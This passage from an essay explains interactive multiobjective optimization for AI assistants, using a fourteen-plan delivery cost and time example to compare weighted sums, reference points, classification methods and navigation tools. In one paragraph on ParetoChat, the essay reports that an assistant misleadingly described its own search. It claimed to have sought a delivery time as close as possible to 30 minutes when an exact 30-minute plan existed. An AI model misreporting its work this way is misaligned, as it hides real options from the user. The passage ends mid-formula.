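# Navigating tradeoff frontiers interactively as a way to learn what AI users want

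## Conflicting objectives, the frontier, and why people struggle to state weights

A user who asks an AI assistant to arrange cheap, fast deliveries is posing a problem in multiobjective optimization, the study of choices in which several measurable aims conflict. Faster delivery usually costs more. The plan this user would like best is presumably somewhere between the cheapest and the fastest, but to find it the assistant would have to know how much the user would pay to save a minute. Most people don't have such a figure in mind, and one they give when asked may be unreliable.

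Researchers in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and scheduling, have worked on this difficulty since the early 1970s. Some of their methods are interactive. The person looks at an attainable outcome, says how it should change, and looks at the next one, until satisfied. Many of these interactive methods never require the person to state weights, which are numbers for how much each aim should count.

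### Fourteen ways to deliver the orders

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) presents a language-model interface for such problems, developed at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. In a small invented example from the paper, the user can choose among 14 plans for delivering the current orders. Each plan has a total cost in euros and an average delivery time in minutes, and less is better on both. Cost and time are the objectives, which are measurable qualities of an outcome that the person wants more or less of. The person whose preferences determine the choice is called the decision maker, or the user when an AI assistant asks about those preferences.

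Four of the plans can be ruled out immediately. Nobody should pay 101,000 euros for an average of 30 minutes when another plan achieves the same average for 100,000. Similarly, (25,000, 34.8) is worse than (25,000, 34), (15,000, 35) is worse than (14,000, 35), and (5,000, 50) is worse than (5,000, 49). The other ten plans are Pareto optimal, which means that no plan improves on them in one objective without doing worse in the other. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) gives a formal definition for problems where less is better. An outcome z\* is Pareto optimal if no other attainable outcome z has zᵢ ≤ z\*ᵢ for every objective i and zⱼ < z\*ⱼ for at least one objective j. The set of all Pareto optimal outcomes is called the frontier, or Pareto front.

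| Cost (euros) | Delivery time (minutes) | Extra euros per minute saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 49 | – |
| 5,000.2 | 45 | 0.05 |
| 5,000.4 | 40 | 0.04 |
| 5,000.5 | 39 | 0.10 |
| 6,000 | 38 | 999.50 |
| 8,000 | 37 | 2,000 |
| 9,000 | 36 | 1,000 |
| 14,000 | 35 | 5,000 |
| 25,000 | 34 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 18,750 |

The ideal and nadir points mark the limits of the values on the frontier. The ideal point combines the best value of each objective, here (5,000, 30), and no plan reaches it. The nadir point combines the worst values, here (100,000, 49). Both are easy to read from a table of ten plans. In larger problems the nadir is much harder to find, and software often uses an estimate.

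The right-hand column of the table gives the tradeoff rate, which is how much of one objective a person must give up for a unit of the other at that point on the frontier. It runs from 4 cents to 18,750 euros a minute and is the same for every user. The marginal rate of substitution varies from user to user. It is the extra cost a user would accept for a minute less and feel neither better nor worse off. Suppose a user would pay 3,000 euros for a minute at any point in the table. Starting from the 38-minute plan, this user buys the next minute at 2,000 euros and the one after at 1,000, then refuses to go further at 5,000 euros a minute and stays at (9,000, 36). Any fixed rate between 1,500 and 5,000 euros a minute leads to the same plan, so even someone with a very rough idea of the value of a minute could choose well here if they could see the table.

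Theorists often assume that a value function, a formula that scores outcomes as the person would rank them, underlies the marginal rate of substitution. If the score always rises when one objective improves and the others stay the same, the highest-scoring outcome lies on the frontier, so there is no need to search elsewhere. Miettinen and colleagues note that value functions are seldom explicitly known. Some methods still assume that one exists, while others assume only that the person has certain levels in mind for the objectives and will be satisfied with an outcome that meets them.

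### What "equal weights" picks

The simplest way to turn a preference into a choice is to pick the plan with the lowest weighted sum, which is the cost times one weight plus the time times another. In Ceyhan's example, the user asked for a solution that balances both objectives equally. The assistant translated this into a weight of one half on each, and the solver returned (9,000, 36).

That result depended on a step the user never saw. Before adding the objectives, the solver rescaled each one so that the best value among the 14 plans became 0 and the worst became 1. It subtracted 5,000 from cost and divided by 96,000, and it subtracted 30 from time and divided by 20. The plan (9,000, 36) then scores 0.5 × 0.0417 + 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1708, just ahead of (14,000, 35) at 0.1719. Without the rescaling, a solver using equal weights would be adding euros to minutes, and (5,000.5, 39) would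 win with a sum of 5,039.5, ahead of (5,000.4, 40) with 5,040.4.

The user's preferences are the same in both calculations, but the weights imply different marginal rates of substitution between time and cost. With raw numbers, equal weights make one minute worth one euro. With rescaled numbers, they make the whole range of time worth the whole range of cost, so a minute is worth 96,000 / 20 = 4,800 euros. In general, the implied price of a minute is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. If the objectives have been rescaled, this ratio is multiplied by the cost range divided by the time range. Equal weights can therefore pick out quite different plans depending on the scaling.

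| How "equal weights" enters the sum | Implied price of a minute | Plan picked |
|---|---|---|
| Cents and minutes | 0.01 euros | (5,000, 49) |
| Euros and minutes | 1 euro | (5,000.5, 39) |
| Thousands of euros and minutes | 1,000 euros | (6,000, 38) |
| Rescaled to the range of all 14 plans | 4,800 euros | (9,000, 36) |
| Rescaled to the range of the ten on the frontier | 5,000 euros | a tie: (9,000, 36) and (14,000, 35) |
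| Rescaled after removing both 30-minute plans | 1,250 euros | (6,000, 38) |

The bottom two rows show that rescaling, the standard cure for the trouble with units, makes the result depend on which plans are used to set the ranges. If the solver takes its ranges from the frontier alone, leaving out four plans that nobody should want, a narrow win becomes an exact tie. If the two 30-minute plans at 100,000 and 101,000 euros are removed from the list, the cost range shrinks to 20,000 euros and the time range to 16 minutes. Equal weights then choose a plan that is two minutes slower and 3,000 euros cheaper, even though they had never come close to choosing either of the removed plans. To compensate, a user who valued a minute at 4,800 euros would have to change the weights from 50:50 to about 21:79 in favour of time, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing that unprompted.

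### Importance and range

Decision analysts have long known about this trap. The UK government's guidance for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of buying a family car. Most buyers would say safety is at or near the top of what matters to them, but if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, safety should have very little weight in the choice. The recommended procedure is swing weighting, in which people look at the difference between the worst and best options on each criterion, give the difference that matters most a weight of 100, and rate the other differences against it. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) states that weights based only on perceived importance are not valid, and calls using them a common mistake among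 inexperienced practitioners.

Better questions only partly fix this problem. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) tested in two experiments whether people's weights change with the range of outcomes. When participants rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. When they used swing weighting, or answered questions about how much of one thing they would trade for another, their weights changed in the right direction but less than the theory requires. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber had already found similar under-adjustment with two other procedures.

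Asking people for the exchange rate between objectives, instead of for weights, has its own problems. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists twelve ways in which people go wrong when they say how much of one objective would make up for a loss on another. One source of error is the form of the question. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people to make pairs of apartments equally attractive, in a choice with three attributes. The resulting weights depended on whether the most or the least important attribute served as the reference in the pairs. Using both as references reduced the distortion.

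In *On the value(s) of time*, Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2021) found that the hourly rate people demanded depended on whether they were asked to set the pay or the amount of work. When people were given a fixed amount of work and asked for the lowest pay they would accept, their hourly rate was stable across jobs of different lengths. When they were given a fixed sum and asked how long they would work for it, their hourly rate rose with the sum. The study concerned paid work, and waiting for a delivery may well be different. Still, a user who puts a price on a minute might have given a different price if asked a slightly different question.

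There is also good evidence that people can report their weights fairly accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen the same choices.

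So people do have some knowledge of their own preferences. But these participants were describing what they had done after making 100 decisions among concrete options. A user who opens a conversation by asking for something cheap and fast hasn't made any such decisions, and doesn't yet know whether saving a minute costs 4 cents or 5,000 euros. I think weights are much easier to report after choosing than before.

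Sometimes people are right to refuse to state a weight. A weighted sum assumes that every minute is worth the same, but the minute between 49 and 48 may matter much more than the one between 35 and 34. It also assumes that how much of one objective a person would give up for another does not depend on the level of a third. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to take the reply "it depends" seriously, since it can be a sign that this assumption has failed.

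### Asking before, after or during the search

Some methods return a neutral compromise without using the person's preferences. In the others, the person is asked for their preferences at one of three times.

Asking for preferences before the search (*a priori*, in the literature) requires the most foresight, because the person has to supply weights, a ranking of the objectives or a set of targets without having seen what is attainable. The computation is simple, though, since the solver has a single formula to optimize. If the resulting plan is disappointing, the person can adjust the numbers and try again, but with little idea which number to change or by how much.

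An assistant that receives no usable numbers still has to choose, so it falls back on its own default preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a series of choices to make as travel assistants and worked out the willingness to pay that their answers implied. A verbal hint from the user only partly solves the problem. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) told three shopping agents to ignore a product's position among the offers and put price first, because the user was price sensitive. The estimated weight on price rose from 2.6 to 6.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2.5 to 7.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2.4 to 9.3 for GPT-4.1. All three models are now old, and some of the differences between them may come from how consistently each one chooses, which estimates of this type cannot separate from the weight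 itself. The defaults may also be sensible on average, though that is of limited use to a user who is in an unusual hurry. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites one study in which language models' valuations of travel time agreed closely with people's, and another in which models differed from one another in how they traded waiting time against money.

Asking after the search (*a posteriori*) means computing the frontier, or a good sample of it, and letting the person pick. The person doesn't have to anticipate what they will want, but may have to read through many options. With ten plans and two objectives this is clearly the best approach, and the user in the example could simply read the table. It scales badly, though. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) worked with a university exam timetable for which the optimizer had produced 4,938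 Pareto optimal schedules, far too many for anyone to read. The objectives ranged from the number of students with two exams at once to the number with five in a row. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that adding objectives makes matters worse, because nearly every solution then becomes Pareto optimal. Computing the whole front also takes a lot of computation. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) develops one remedy, pruning the list to a few representative plans. The person then has less to read, but the plan that would have suited them best may be among those cut.

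The interactive approach is to ask people for their preferences during the search. The person sees one or a few outcomes, reacts, and sees what results. According to Miettinen and colleagues, this saves computation, since the solver only works out the part of the frontier that the person cares about, and it keeps the number of comparisons at each step small. They particularly emphasize learning. Someone who asks for 30 minutes and gets back a plan at 25,000 euros and 34 minutes has learned something about the problem and, quite possibly, about how much those minutes matter to them. The person may change their mind halfway through and never needs a complete set of preferences. There is also reason to expect better answers, since the Government Analysis Function reports that people who rank options tend to give the same ranking again, whereas direct ratings of how strongly they prefer one option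 to another are less repeatable.

In exchange, the person has to stay involved and attentive in every round, and Miettinen and colleagues list fatigue among the ordinary reasons a search ends. The person also has to understand the questions, or the solver can't use the answers. Depending on the method, they may have to give target values, say which objectives should improve and which may get worse, or choose between two plans. Ceyhan suspects that business users find all of these rather technical and would rather just say what they want.

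## How a stated wish is turned into an attainable outcome

A person may respond to a plan with a target, a complaint or a whole sentence. To use any of these, a solver needs a formula that gives each outcome a single number, called a scalarizing function. The person's answer sets some of the formula's parameters, and the solver finds the attainable outcome with the lowest number. Interactive methods ask different questions and use different formulas, but they share this step. The choice of formula matters because some formulas can never return certain outcomes, whatever the person says.

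### The plan that no weights can select

The weighted sum is the most familiar scalarizing function, but no choice of weights makes it prefer the plan (8,000, 37) to both (6,000, 38) and (9,000, 36). Suppose the weights value a minute at p euros. The plan costs 2,000 euros more than (6,000, 38) and saves one minute, so it has the lower sum only if p is above 2,000. It costs 1,000 euros less than (9,000, 36) and takes one minute longer, so it has the lower sum only if p is below 1,000. No value of p satisfies both conditions, and rescaling doesn't help because it only changes which weights correspond to which price.

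The straight line joining (6,000, 38) and (9,000, 36) passes through 7,500 euros at 37 minutes, so the plan (8,000, 37) lies 500 euros above it. For any weights, one end of that line scores better than a plan above it. Ceyhan uses the standard terms, in which an outcome on the frontier is supported if some set of weights selects it and unsupported otherwise. The plan (5,000.2, 45) is also unsupported, because selecting it would require a minute to be worth both more than 5 cents and less than 4 cents. The other eight plans on the frontier are supported.

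A manager who has promised restaurants an average of 37 minutes could easily want the missing plan. The manager might pay 2,000 euros to get from 38 minutes to 37 but refuse to pay another 1,000 to get to 36. If the manager searches by adjusting weights, the result jumps from the 6,000-euro plan to the 9,000-euro plan as p passes 1,500, with no sign that another plan lies between them.

A cap avoids the problem. If the solver minimizes cost among plans that take at most 37 minutes, it returns (8,000, 37). Strict priorities are cruder because they optimize the first objective however much worse the other becomes. Putting cost first gives (5,000, 49), and putting time first gives (100,000, 30).

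### Measuring the shortfall from a target

*The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* (Wierzbicki, 1979) proposed asking people what value they want for each objective instead of asking them for weights. Wierzbicki argued that nobody in a supermarket thinks about preferences over bundles of goods. A shopper goes in for milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for a son, and may also buy a toy if there is money left. The desired values, or aspiration levels, together form a reference point, and it doesn't matter whether any plan can reach it.

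To use a reference point, the solver needs what Wierzbicki called an achievement function. When less is better on every objective, a common version is:

maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the value of objective i in the plan being scored and rᵢ is the value the person asked for. The difference is positive if the plan falls short of the target and negative if the plan beats it. The positive factors wᵢ make euros and minutes comparable. The first term is the largest scaled shortfall, and the second is the sum of all the differences multiplied by a small positive number ρ. The solver picks the plan with the lowest total.

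Suppose the person asks for (8,000, 37). That plan has no shortfall on either objective, so it scores 0. Every other plan on the frontier is worse on cost or time, so its largest shortfall is positive. With a small enough ρ, the solver therefore returns the (8,000, 37) plan whatever the scaling factors are, even though no weighted sum could select it. The person doesn't have to guess the plan's values exactly. If each objective is scaled by its range over all 14 plans, asking for the unattainable (7,500, 37) produces the same plan.

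The small sum breaks ties. Suppose the person asks for 8,000 euros and 33 minutes. With the same scaling, (14,000, 35) has shortfalls of 6,000 / 96,000 = 0.0625 on cost and 2 / 20 = 0.1 on time. Its largest shortfall is 0.1, and no plan has a smaller one. But (15,000, 35) also scores 0.1 on the first term, because the extra 1,000 euros doesn't change the largest shortfall. Without the sum, the solver could return that plan, which wastes 1,000 euros.

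Luque, Ruiz and colleagues, in *On the Use of the Lp Distance in Reference Point-based Approaches*, point out that the largest-shortfall formula does not let a smaller deviation on one objective make up for a larger one on another. In this example, the cost of the 35-minute plan could rise to 17,600 euros before it affected the first term. A user who would happily accept a slightly worse delay for a big saving may therefore have to move the target several times.

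The formula also improves on targets that are too modest. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, distinguishes three cases. If the target is out of reach, the solver returns a plan close to it. If the target is exactly on the frontier, the solver returns the target itself. If the target is attainable with room to spare, the result should be better than the target. For instance, a request for (20,000, 38) yields (9,000, 36).

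Goal programming, an older approach, minimizes the distance to the target, so it does not improve on a target that is already attainable. Given the target (15,000, 35), it returns exactly that plan, because the distance is zero, even though another plan is just as fast and 1,000 euros cheaper. Wierzbicki compares it to a staff that stops for drinks once it has met the boss's targets, whereas a perfect staff would keep improving the result.

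A request in ordinary language often contains only part of a reference point. In a ParetoChat session that Ceyhan reports, the user asked for a delivery time of around 30 minutes and didn't give a target cost. The assistant used a reference point and returned a plan with a cost of 25,000 euros and a delivery time of 34 minutes. With equal weights and range scaling, any target cost between 5,000 and 80,000 euros would have led to this plan, so the missing number hardly mattered. But the assistant misleadingly told the user that it had looked for a delivery time as close as possible to 30 minutes, when the list contained a plan with exactly 30, at 100,000 euros.

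### Which outcomes each formula can reach

Miettinen and colleagues describe what different achievement functions guarantee, assuming the solver finds each function's lowest value. The table applies those results, and the corresponding result for weighted sums, to the delivery example with range scaling. An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better on every objective, though it may still be possible to improve some objectives without worsening the others.

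| Formula | What the solver returns | What some setting can reach | Frontier plans within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, positive weights | Always a Pareto optimal outcome | Supported outcomes only | 8 of 10 |
| Largest shortfall alone | Possibly only a weakly Pareto optimal outcome | The whole frontier | 10 of 10 |
| Largest shortfall plus small sum | Always a Pareto optimal outcome | Outcomes with tradeoff rates below a limit | 7 of 10 if ρ = 0.0001; all 10 if ρ = 0.000001 |

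The limit in the bottom row comes from ρ. Wierzbicki shows that the formula can return only outcomes whose tradeoff rates, in scaled units, are at most 1 + 1/ρ, or 10,001 if ρ is 0.0001. Moving from (5,000, 49) to (5,000.5, 39) cuts the time by half its range and raises the cost by about five millionths of its range, a rate of roughly 96,000. The solver therefore never returns the cheapest plan, even when the person names it as the target. Wierzbicki considers this sensible, since people usually don't mind losing a tiny percentage on one objective for a large gain on another. Few people would wait ten minutes longer to save 50 cents on all the current orders, but a user who asks for the lowest possible cost still gets a plan that costs slightly more.

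### Trying targets, with neighbours for comparison

The reference point method repeats this step in rounds. The person first sees information about the problem, including the ideal point and an estimate of the nadir if possible, and then names a target. The solver returns an outcome, then shifts the target along one objective at a time by the distance between the original target and that outcome, and solves again for each shifted target. With k objectives, the person gets k + 1 outcomes to compare.

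For the target (8,000, 33), the main result is (14,000, 35), at a scaled distance of about 0.118. Shifting the target's cost by that distance gives roughly (19,300, 33), for which the solver returns the faster plan (25,000, 34). Shifting its time instead gives roughly (8,000, 35.4), for which the solver returns the cheaper plan (9,000, 36). The user can now see that, compared with the main result, a plan one minute faster costs 11,000 more and a plan one minute slower costs 5,000 less. They can accept one of the three plans or name a new target.

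The size of the shift depends on how realistic the target was. The farther a target is from the frontier, the more widely spaced the alternatives it brings up. A user who names (8,000, 37) sees the same plan three times.

The method doesn't require the user's answers to be consistent from one round to the next. Wierzbicki argued that a program should accept targets as instructions and not try to outguess its user by modeling their preferences. But the method gives the user little help. Miettinen and colleagues note that it doesn't necessarily lead to more satisfactory outcomes, and that even someone who knew their own value function exactly could not derive the next target from it. They call methods with this property ad hoc.

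### Saying what may get worse

A user who sets a reference point can request improvements on every objective at once, and so can keep making impossible requests. Classification methods prevent this by having the user sort the objectives by how each should change from the current outcome. Because that outcome is Pareto optimal, the user must let at least one objective get worse.

STEM (the step method), from 1971, is one of the earliest interactive methods. It begins with a compromise that minimizes the largest weighted distance from the ideal point. The person says which objectives have unacceptable values and which are good enough to relax, and limits how bad each relaxed objective may become. The solver then moves the unacceptable values as close to their ideals as those limits allow.

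In the delivery example, STEM's weighting formula starts the user at a 39-minute plan costing 5,000.50 euros. If the user wants a faster plan and will let the cost rise to 8,000 euros, the solver finds a 37-minute plan at that price. Choosing the limit is the hard part. A limit of 5,900 euros returns the original plan, because saving the next minute costs another 999.50 euros. A limit can also be too high. STEM sets the weight of a relaxed objective to zero, so with a limit of 15,000 euros it treats the 35-minute plans at 14,000 and 15,000 euros as equal. A related method, the satisficing trade-off method (STOM), can calculate the necessary sacrifice from local tradeoff rates, so the user only has to say what should improve.

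NIMBUS, which Miettinen and colleagues describe in its later, synchronous form, gives the person five classes to choose from. An objective may be one that should:

- improve as far as possible
- improve until it reaches a stated level
- stay at least as good as it is now
- get worse, but only up to a stated limit
- change freely for the moment

Suppose the current plan is (9,000, 36). The user puts cost in the first class and time in the fourth, with a limit of 37 minutes. The current plan and (8,000, 37) are the only plans on the frontier that cost at most 9,000 euros and take at most 37 minutes, so the solver returns the cheaper one, (8,000, 37). If the user raises the limit to 38 minutes, the solver returns (6,000, 38). The main NIMBUS formula always returns a Pareto optimal outcome. The user can also go back to earlier plans or ask for plans between any two.

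The other part of the method addresses the fact that the same words fit several formulas. In *Synchronous approach in interactive multiobjective optimization*, Miettinen and Mäkelä (2006) proposed solving several scalarizing functions from the same preference information instead of just one. NIMBUS can show up to four results. For the three extra formulas, it converts the classification into a reference point, using the ideal value for an objective the user wants improved as far as possible and the stated limit for one that may get worse. In this example, the reference point is (5,000, 37).

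With this target, the achievement function again returns (8,000, 37), and so does a formula that measures improvement from the nadir point. The fourth formula, from STOM, measures distance from a point slightly better than the ideal. If that point is one euro and one minute better, the result is (5,000.4, 40), three minutes over the user's limit. The main formula treats 37 minutes as a hard limit, while this one treats it as a target that a low enough cost can outweigh. If the assistant shows both plans, the user can say which reading was right, and the assistant doesn't have to guess.

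### Where the weights went

These methods are often described as working without weights, and it's true that the person doesn't state any. The achievement function still contains them, as the factors wᵢ. Even when ParetoChat uses a reference point, Ceyhan's examples include a weight for each objective among the parameters that the language model fills in. If the target is off the frontier, those factors can determine which plan the person sees. Here is what a request for (8,000, 33) returns:

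| How the solver scales the shortfalls | Plan returned |
|---|---|
| Euros and minutes, unscaled | (8,000, 37) |
| Thousands of euros and minutes | (9,000, 36) |
| Ranges of all 14 plans | (14,000, 35) |
| Ranges after removing both 30-minute plans | (9,000, 36) |

This is the same problem that made "equal weights" ambiguous, and once again plans that nobody chose can affect the result. In the 1979 paper, Wierzbicki rejected the objection that choosing scales amounts to choosing weights. He argued that any measurement needs a reasonable scale, and that an analyst can work out the implied weights once the decision has been made. That seems right about the end of a search but too optimistic about the first rounds, when targets are mostly wishes and the hidden factors have a large effect on the result. Their influence fades as the person learns what is attainable and moves the target towards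 it, since someone who asks for (8,000, 37) gets it under every scaling in the table.

They also affect which plan the person sees first, before saying anything. STEM starts at (5,000.5, 39). The implementation of the reference point method that Ceyhan tested uses the ideal point as its first target and scales by the ranges, which would give (25,000, 34) in this example. Both plans count as neutral compromises, but they differ by almost 20,000 euros.

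Some methods deliberately use the weights to express preferences. *A classification of the weighting schemes in reference point procedures* examined nine schemes and separated those that only put the objectives on a common scale from those that favour some targets over others, either by the method's design or the user's decision. Ruiz, Miettinen and colleagues (2012) likewise describe a spectrum from purely normalizing weights to fully preferential ones. A user who is told only that a system needs no weights from them can't know where on this spectrum the system's own weights fall.

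Kaliszewski, in *Weight versus reference point multiple criteria decision making methods*, shows how to reduce one kind of method to the other. The solver in effect follows a line from the reference point to the frontier, in a direction set by the scaling factors. In a reference point method, the person moves the reference point while the direction stays fixed, so several rounds produce a "forest" of parallel lines. A weight method instead produces a "fan", because every line starts from the same point just beyond the ideal and the weights change its direction.

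The exact equivalence concerns a variant in which the person names an aspiration point, with the levels they hope for, and a reservation point, with the levels they would accept. The line runs through both points. If the aspiration point is held fixed just beyond the ideal, moving the reservation point only turns the line, as changing the weights does. Otherwise, the person can also shift the line.

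Wierzbicki gives a formula for converting targets into weights. Each objective's weight is proportional to its range divided by the gap between its target and its ideal value, so a more ambitious target means a larger weight. For a target of 8,000 euros and 37 minutes, the frontier's ranges give 95,000 / 3,000, or about 31.7, for cost and 19 / 7, or about 2.7, for time. Scaled to add up to 100, the weights are about 92 and 8. A solver that minimizes the largest weighted distance from the ideal with these weights returns (8,000, 37). A user could easily ask for 8,000 euros and 37 minutes, but it's hard to imagine one arriving at 92:8 by introspection.

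Because these weights apply to the largest distance instead of a total, the solver can still reach plans that a weighted sum would miss. With the same scaling, a weighted sum using 92:8 returns (5,000.5, 39). An analyst can work out afterwards which largest-distance weights lead to the plan at (8,000, 37), but no weights would make a weighted sum return it.

The two kinds of method still require different input from the person. According to Kaliszewski, weight methods usually have the person choose between outcomes and then turn the choice into conditions on the weights, while reference point methods have the person name a target. He found no decisive evidence about which input is safer to ask for, though he suspected that targets suit people who decide intuitively.

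Classification hides fewer choices from the user in a problem with only two objectives, like this one. When one objective should improve and the other has a limit, the main NIMBUS formula finds the best value of the first within that limit, and the scaling has almost no effect. With a third objective, such as the number of late orders, a user might ask for fewer late orders and lower cost at the same time. The estimated ranges then determine how the solver divides the improvement between the two.

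## Moving along the frontier in real time

A user who states a wish as a target or a classification waits for the solver and then sees a new outcome, but not the outcomes in between. A user who jumps from 9,000 euros and 36 minutes to 25,000 euros and 34 minutes misses the plan at 14,000 euros, which saves half as much time for less than a third of the extra cost.

Navigation methods show the user the outcomes that lie between solutions. The user picks a direction, watches the values change on a screen, and can stop or turn at any time. *Navigation in Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Allmendinger, Ehrgott and colleagues, 2015) defines navigation as movement through a set of points, guided by the decision maker, to find the Pareto optimal outcome that person likes best. *Interactive Nonconvex Pareto Navigator for Multiobjective Optimization* (Hartikainen, Miettinen and Klamroth, 2019)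 divides such a method into three parts: the set of points the user moves through, the controls for direction and speed, and, if the points are only approximations, a final step that finds a real outcome close to the chosen one.

They also want the user to wait no more than a couple of seconds for each new outcome. This is hard when a single outcome may require a long computer simulation, and navigation methods differ largely in how they keep the wait short.

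### Pareto Race

The oldest of these ideas is the reference direction approach, which Korhonen and Laakso published in 1986. As in the reference point method, the user looks at the current outcome z and names a target r. But the solver doesn't go straight to the outcome that best fits r. It slides a temporary target along the line from z to r,

r(t) = z + t(r − z),

and for a series of values of t it finds the attainable outcome with the smallest value of

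maxᵢ (zᵢ − rᵢ(t)) / wᵢ

where zᵢ now stands for the values of the outcome being scored and wᵢ puts the objectives on a common scale. The straight line from z to r usually runs through unattainable territory, and this step projects it onto the frontier as a path.

Suppose the user is at (9,000, 36) in the delivery example and asks for 30 minutes at 25,000 euros. With each objective scaled by its range over all 14 plans, the plan (14,000, 35) appears when the temporary target has moved 11 percent of the way to r. At 46 percent, (25,000, 34) replaces it and is still the best fit when the target reaches r. If the user continues in the same direction, the 100,000-euro plan appears at about 225 percent. The reference point method would have returned (25,000, 34) as its main result, and the user would have had to find the cheaper plan some other way.

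The original approach, as Miettinen and colleagues describe it, displayed the path as a set of curves, one per objective, with a cursor that the user could move back and forth to read off the numbers. The user picks the best outcome on the path and names a new target from there. If the best outcome is the one they started from, the procedure looks for another direction that might lead to a better one. This test works only under fairly strong assumptions about the problem and the user's preferences.

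Pareto Race, which Korhonen and Wallenius published in 1988, made this more like driving. The screen shows a bar and a number for each objective, and the bars grow and shrink as the user moves. Nieminen (2024), in *Navigation Methods in Multiobjective Optimization*, a review of 23 papers, lists the keyboard controls. The user can speed up, slow down or go backwards. To turn, they choose an objective to improve further, and the program changes direction. They can also fix an objective, so that later outcomes can't be worse on it than the current one, and remove that limit later. With three or more objectives, this lets them protect a gain while exploring the rest.

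Pareto Race can move along the true frontier because it handles only linear problems, in which every objective and constraint is a weighted sum of the quantities to be decided. In such problems, a solver can follow the best outcome as the target moves, without starting again at each position. Applications have included stockpiling critical materials for a national emergency and choosing between designs for flexible factories.

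### Pareto Navigator

Many engineering problems are neither linear nor quick to solve. Pareto Navigator, which Eskelinen and colleagues published in 2010, gets around this by doing the slow work before the user sits down. Miettinen and colleagues set out the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. The software takes a small set of Pareto optimal outcomes, computed in advance, and builds a many-sided surface from them. The best and worst values in the set serve as estimates of the ideal and nadir points.
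2. The user picks a starting point, for example one of the computed outcomes.
3. The user names a target r. The direction of travel is d = r − c, where c is the current point.
4. The user sets a speed, which is the size of each step.
5. The software moves a temporary target along the direction, finds the matching point on the surface and shows it at once. It repeats this until the user stops, and the user can then choose a new direction.
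6. When the user likes a point, the software goes back to the original problem and finds a real Pareto optimal outcome near it.

In the fifth step, the software solves this problem for ever larger values of α:

minimize maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ(α)), subject to Az ≤ b, with r(α) = c + αd

Each scaling factor wᵢ is one divided by the estimated range of objective i. The inequalities Az ≤ b describe the region enclosed by the flat sides of the surface. The maximum makes the formula nonlinear. The standard way to remove it is to add a variable ξ, require that ξ be at least wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ(α)) for every i, and minimize ξ. This gives a small linear program, which a computer solves almost instantly however slow the original simulation is.

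The drawback is that the user sees an approximation. Suppose the software had computed only (6,000, 38), (9,000, 36) and (14,000, 35) and joined them with straight lines. Halfway from the first to the second, the user sees a plan at 7,500 euros and 37 minutes, but no such plan exists. With that point as its target, the final step returns (8,000, 37), which costs 500 euros more than the plan shown on the screen.

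Pareto Navigator isn't, strictly speaking, meant for a case like this, because it assumes a convex problem, in which the frontier never bulges to the worse side of a line between two of its points. The extension by Hartikainen and colleagues drops that assumption. It builds the surface with PAINT, which keeps every computed outcome and includes no approximated point that beats one of them. If (8,000, 37) were among the computed plans, (7,500, 37) could not appear on the screen.

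A frontier without this shape may also have gaps, which would keep a user from moving to the other side. The extension bridges them with artificial points that are almost, but not quite, worse in every respect than a real outcome. If there were a gap between the plans at 14,000 and 25,000 euros, a user crossing it might see a cost of 20,000 euros with a delivery time barely under 35 minutes. The user would have little reason to stop there, because the 14,000-euro plan is almost as fast. Larger artificial pieces can mislead the user more about what is attainable.

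As in NIMBUS, the user can set targets for some objectives and upper limits for others, and leave the rest free to change. In their tests, Hartikainen and colleagues let the temporary target move up to twice as far as the user's own target, so that someone who asked for too little could keep going. The problems along the way now include some yes-or-no variables, so they are harder than plain linear programs but still take far less computation than the original problem.

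### Sliders for radiotherapy

In radiotherapy, planners try to destroy a tumour with radiation while sparing the healthy organs around it. A modern machine can vary the intensity across each beam, so there are a great many treatment plans to choose from. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, planners commonly set weights for their aims, let the software optimize a plan, look at the result and adjust the weights until the plan is clinically acceptable. They describe this as a time-consuming process of trial and error.

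The navigation system that Monz and colleagues published in 2008 replaces the weights with sliders. Planners see a radar chart, a diagram shaped like a spider's web with one axis per objective. Each axis shows the current value and the range still available. Planners drag one handle on the axis to change the current value and another to set an upper limit, which excludes all plans beyond it and updates the ranges on the other axes.

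The software keeps up because it only mixes plans that it has already computed. If x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵐ⁾ are the stored plans, it considers mixtures v₁x⁽¹⁾ + … + vₘx⁽ᵐ⁾ whose shares v are not negative and add up to one. The method assumes that the objectives are convex, which guarantees that a mixture does at least as well on each objective as the average of its ingredients. When the planner drags objective k to a value τ, the software looks for the mixture that achieves τ, respects all the limits and minimizes

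maxᵢ≠ₖ (yᵢ − zᵢ)

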